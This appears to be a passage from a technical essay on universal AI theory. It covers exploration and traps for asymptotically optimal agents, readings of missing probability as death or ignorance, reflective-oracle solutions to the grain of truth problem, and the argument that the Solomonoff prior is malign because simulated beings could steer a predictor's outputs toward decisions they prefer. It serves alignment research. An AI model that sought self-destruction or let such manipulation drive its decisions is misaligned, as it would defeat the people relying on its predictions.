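Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent caught in a trap where every action gives zero reward counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any might contain "hidden treasure". If the 95% hypothesis in the dogmatic example is true, AIXI keeps its modest reward, while the Thompson sampler eventually deviates and gets zero reward forever.

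Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and a "No Heaven" assumption holds, every event either happens or stops being accessible, with probability 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible with probability 1 in every computable environment. An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. The "No Heaven" assumption is that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever.

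The proof uses an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has tried a certain policy n times in the recurring situation, then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and an agent that has made only n − 1 attempts can't tell it apart from the true one. If the agent stopped there, it would always get less reward than it could in the imitation, so it has to try again, whatever n is. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

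Destruction is one such event. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally find some way to do so. They prove a similar theorem for weak asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the average gap go to zero. They include Thompson sampling among the agents this theorem covers, although Leike and colleagues had left open whether it is weakly optimal. Thompson sampling runs the same risk either way, for a more direct reason. The imitation environment never loses weight relative to the true one until the agent makes another attempt, so the agent will keep drawing the imitation environment until it makes one.

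Suppose an agent is in a computable environment that satisfies the No Heaven assumption and, under its policy, there is a positive probability that some event remains accessible forever without the agent ever causing it. Then there is some computable environment in which the agent doesn't reliably approach the best possible value. An agent that relies on its prior to stay away from an untested danger therefore can't also have a guarantee that experience will correct every error in the prior.

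AIXI's prior can lead it to stop trying an action that might later give a higher reward. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this step never coming, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying action 1 at the start raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and fails, it becomes more than 99% sure that action 1 will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from action 0, so it stops trying. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable because exploring can be dangerous.

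The trade-off is less severe if the environment is recoverable and the discounts are well behaved. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that has acted as badly as possible up to step t can then switch to the best policy with a loss of value that shrinks to zero as t grows. This assumption rules out permanent traps. Under both assumptions, the average reward that Thompson sampling loses per step, compared with following the best policy from the start, also goes to zero.

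Cohen and colleagues instead assume a trustworthy mentor. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to the mentor, handing over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. It no longer needs a prior that happens to make it avoid the right things, but it may never discover a good strategy that the mentor wouldn't have tried.

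### When the predictions run out

An agent that explores still needs an assumption about what happens when a program stops printing percepts. AIXI's environments are semimeasures, so the probabilities they assign to the next percept can add up to less than 1. The usual formula for value adds up only the rewards that arrive. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that this is equivalent to assigning the missing probability to a permanent death state where the reward is always zero.

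This makes the range of rewards matter more than it should. With rewards between 0 and 1, death is as bad as the worst life. If we subtract 1 from every reward, death becomes as good as the best life, and the agent may seek it. Subtracting a constant from all rewards would make no difference to an agent whose probabilities added up to 1.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proposes another reading, on which the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. The semimeasure ν then stands for a credal set, the set C(ν) of all probability distributions p that give every event A at least as much as ν does. Each of these distributions assigns the missing probability to continuations in its own way. For a bounded utility u that is never negative, the Choquet integral gives the lowest expected utility in the set:

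$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db \;=\; \min_{p \in C(\nu)} E_p[u]$$

For an ordinary probability distribution, the left side is the expected utility. For a semimeasure, missing probability counts towards "utility is at least b" only if every possible continuation has utility at least b.

The paper's example has two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts for 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 on either reading. For always choosing action 2, the death reading gives 2/3. The ignorance reading adds the lowest possible reward for every step after the predictions run out, so the answer depends on which rewards the agent considers possible. (For negative rewards, the integral has an extra term, but it still gives the lowest expected utility.)

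| Lowest possible reward | Action 2, death | Action 2, ignorance | Better action under ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

The two readings lead to opposite actions in the top row. The paper proves that they agree whenever the lowest possible reward is 0, which is why the usual formula works on both. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards reverses the agent's choice under ignorance, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0.

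A technical advantage of the ignorance reading is that if an algorithm can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility from below, one can also approximate the resulting value from below. On the death reading, this isn't always possible when rewards are negative. But ignorance alone doesn't justify planning for the worst case, as the paper concedes. The machine still determines how much probability is missing and how the rest is divided among environments, so the credal set covers only a small part of the uncertainty about the prior.

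### Agents that predict other agents

The guarantees so far assume that the true environment is in the agent's class. This assumption fails when the environment contains another agent like AIXI. The usual class contains environments that a program can approximate from below. AIXI chooses actions by comparing values that no program can compute, so its behaviour generally falls outside the class.

Simply adding such agents leads to a regress. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If each player simulates the other to predict its choice, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither simulation finishes. The grain of truth problem, as game theorists call it, is to find a class that contains the best responses to its own members.

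Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult the device. A question names a machine T, an input x, a symbol α and a number p, and asks whether T prints α with a probability above p. For each machine and input, there must be probabilities q_α that satisfy

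$$\sum_\alpha q_\alpha = 1, \qquad q_\alpha \ge \lambda_T(\alpha|x)$$

where λ_T(α|x) is the chance that T actually prints α. The oracle answers yes if p is below q_α and no if p is above it. If they are equal, it may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will print α with probability above 1/2, then prints β if the answer is yes and α if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine prints α with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

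A Bayesian agent can find its best action by asking the oracle which of two actions has the higher value, without simulating anyone. Its strategy therefore belongs to the class of strategies that machines with the oracle can carry out, and so does a mixture that dominates that class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if Bayesian players with this mixture as their prior repeatedly play the same known game, they eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do noticeably better by changing strategy alone. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) notes that Bayesian agents may keep playing badly if the game is unknown. Thompson samplers still converge in that case.

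The repaired prior still depends on the machine, because the construction allows any positive weights that a program can approximate from below. The construction also adds a new choice, because the oracle has to complete the machine's probabilities if the machine prints nothing, and 90% for α is as acceptable as 10%. Different reflective oracles can therefore give different predictions for the same machine, and the theorems assume that all players share one oracle.

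The prior's weights can still affect behavior when agents converge to an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a small class of strategies, each of which cooperates until some step, or forever, but defects permanently once anyone has defected. Whatever weights a player assigns to these strategies, the class contains a best response. A patient player who is nearly sure the other will always cooperate will also always cooperate, while one who expects a defection at step 50 may defect at step 49 and end cooperation for good.

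*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further and has the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that produces both, so the agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose. A universe with two copies of one program usually has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. The paper proves that a Solomonoff prior over universes therefore always creates some statistical dependence between the agent's policy and its surroundings.

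The strength of the dependence can decide what the agent does. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability s, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth 5 − 4s, so it cooperates when s is above 5/7. At odds of 9 to 1 for the same choice, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. If a change of machine lowers these odds by four bits, a factor of 16, s falls to 0.36 and the agent defects, because cooperating is now worth 1.08 and defecting 3.56. The paper's agents are guaranteed to approach an equilibrium relative to their own beliefs, but that guarantee does not rule out this difference.

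### Reasoners inside the prior

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior may contain biases that nobody designed. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the argument with examples. It starts from the fact that some programs simulate entire universes, and such a program may be short if its universe has simple laws. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and gain control of large parts of them. A program can simulate such a universe and print whatever appears at a certain place in it.

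If the beings realise that someone elsewhere bases important decisions on a universal prior, they have a reason to control the output of the program that simulates them. They could make the output match the person's data up to an important decision, then continue it in whatever way leads to the decision they prefer. The program would fit all the evidence so far, so only the prior would distinguish it from one that simulates the person's own universe and prints what the person's sensors record.

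Let h be the length of the honest program and m the length of the manipulators' program. The beings have many possible targets, so let s be the share of their program's weight that goes to this one. The odds in favour of manipulation are then roughly

$$s \cdot 2^{\,h-m}$$

The honest program has to specify where in its universe the sensors are, which could take many bits. The beings can pick a place that is easy to describe and concentrate on the most important decisions. If this saves 40 bits, the odds are about a million to one for manipulation when s is 2^(−20) and about a million to one against it when s is 2^(−60). These figures are invented, and there is no general way to find the true ones because K isn't computable.

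The reference machine affects both lengths and also s, because the beings have to guess which machine the person uses. An unusual machine might be a poor target. One could choose a machine on which the honest program is one bit long, which would keep the manipulators' weight below the honest program's. But someone who could write that program would already know the laws and the location that they were supposed to discover by induction.

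Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits how often such manipulation can succeed. Each large error reduces the manipulators' advantage over the honest program. If they start with odds of a million to one in their favor, they can give the true next digit a thousandth of the honest program's probability only about twice. This limit is reassuring for ordinary predictions, but less so for irreversible decisions.

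*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses a different objection, based on computing power. The user has to run all these simulated universes to evaluate the prior, and so has far more computing power than anyone inside them. But the beings would have to understand the user well enough to exploit the prior, so the argument requires that understanding the prior takes far less computing power than using it. One reply there is that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. For example, a formula gives the sum of the first trillion whole numbers at once, while adding them one by one takes a trillion steps. That makes a gap plausible in general, but doesn't show that the beings could identify a particular user and decision.

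One might also tell an agent to ignore the possibility that it is being simulated. This works only if the agent's decisions don't depend on the unmodified prior, because the manipulators' programs affect its predictions even if it ignores them. A speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run, would penalise simulated universes, but it would also penalise a program that simulates our universe without manipulation. Since nobody can compute M, the argument applies to actual predictors only if they can find and run programs like the manipulators'.

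### Trained predictors

Predictors used in practice learn from examples. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that the most advanced AI systems are pretrained mainly to predict the next token, a short piece of text. Training usually penalises a predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct next symbol. On average, this penalty is lowest when the predictor's probabilities match those of the process generating the training data.

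One way to approximate Solomonoff's prior is to feed random bits to a reference machine and train a predictor on the outputs. The predictor's expectations then depend on the choice of machine. Given enough outputs, a good learner will give another 0 after ten 0s a probability of 4/5 if it trains on toy machine A and 1/5 if it trains on machine B, counting only outputs that continue. More training brings each predictor closer to its own machine's prior, so it doesn't make the two agree.

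Systems trained on human text have no explicit reference machine. The text largely takes its place, and people choose which text to include and how to divide it into tokens. The text doesn't determine predictions for situations unlike any in it, because many functions fit the same examples. Which function a neural network learns depends on its architecture, initial state and training method. These act like a prior, so networks that differ in them can generalise differently from the same data.

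The invariance theorem doesn't cover trained networks, though, because the probabilities given by a network of fixed size needn't stay within a fixed factor of those given by any universal prior. Suppose a predictor sees only the last 1,000 digits and has stopped learning. Once these are all 0, its input stays the same for as long as more 0s arrive, so it gives each new 0 the same probability. If that probability is 99.9%, it gives a further 10,000 zeros a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Unlike M's value for a string of 0s, this probability keeps shrinking towards zero as the run gets longer.

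The inherited assumptions can also affect actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares its agents to models that predict both percepts and actions, but notes that developers typically use the trained predictor only as the starting point for a policy, which they then improve with rewards. This further training can correct a mistaken expectation about an action if the system tries that action. But if the starting policy almost never tries it, the system gets as little evidence about it as AIXI does under a dogmatic prior.
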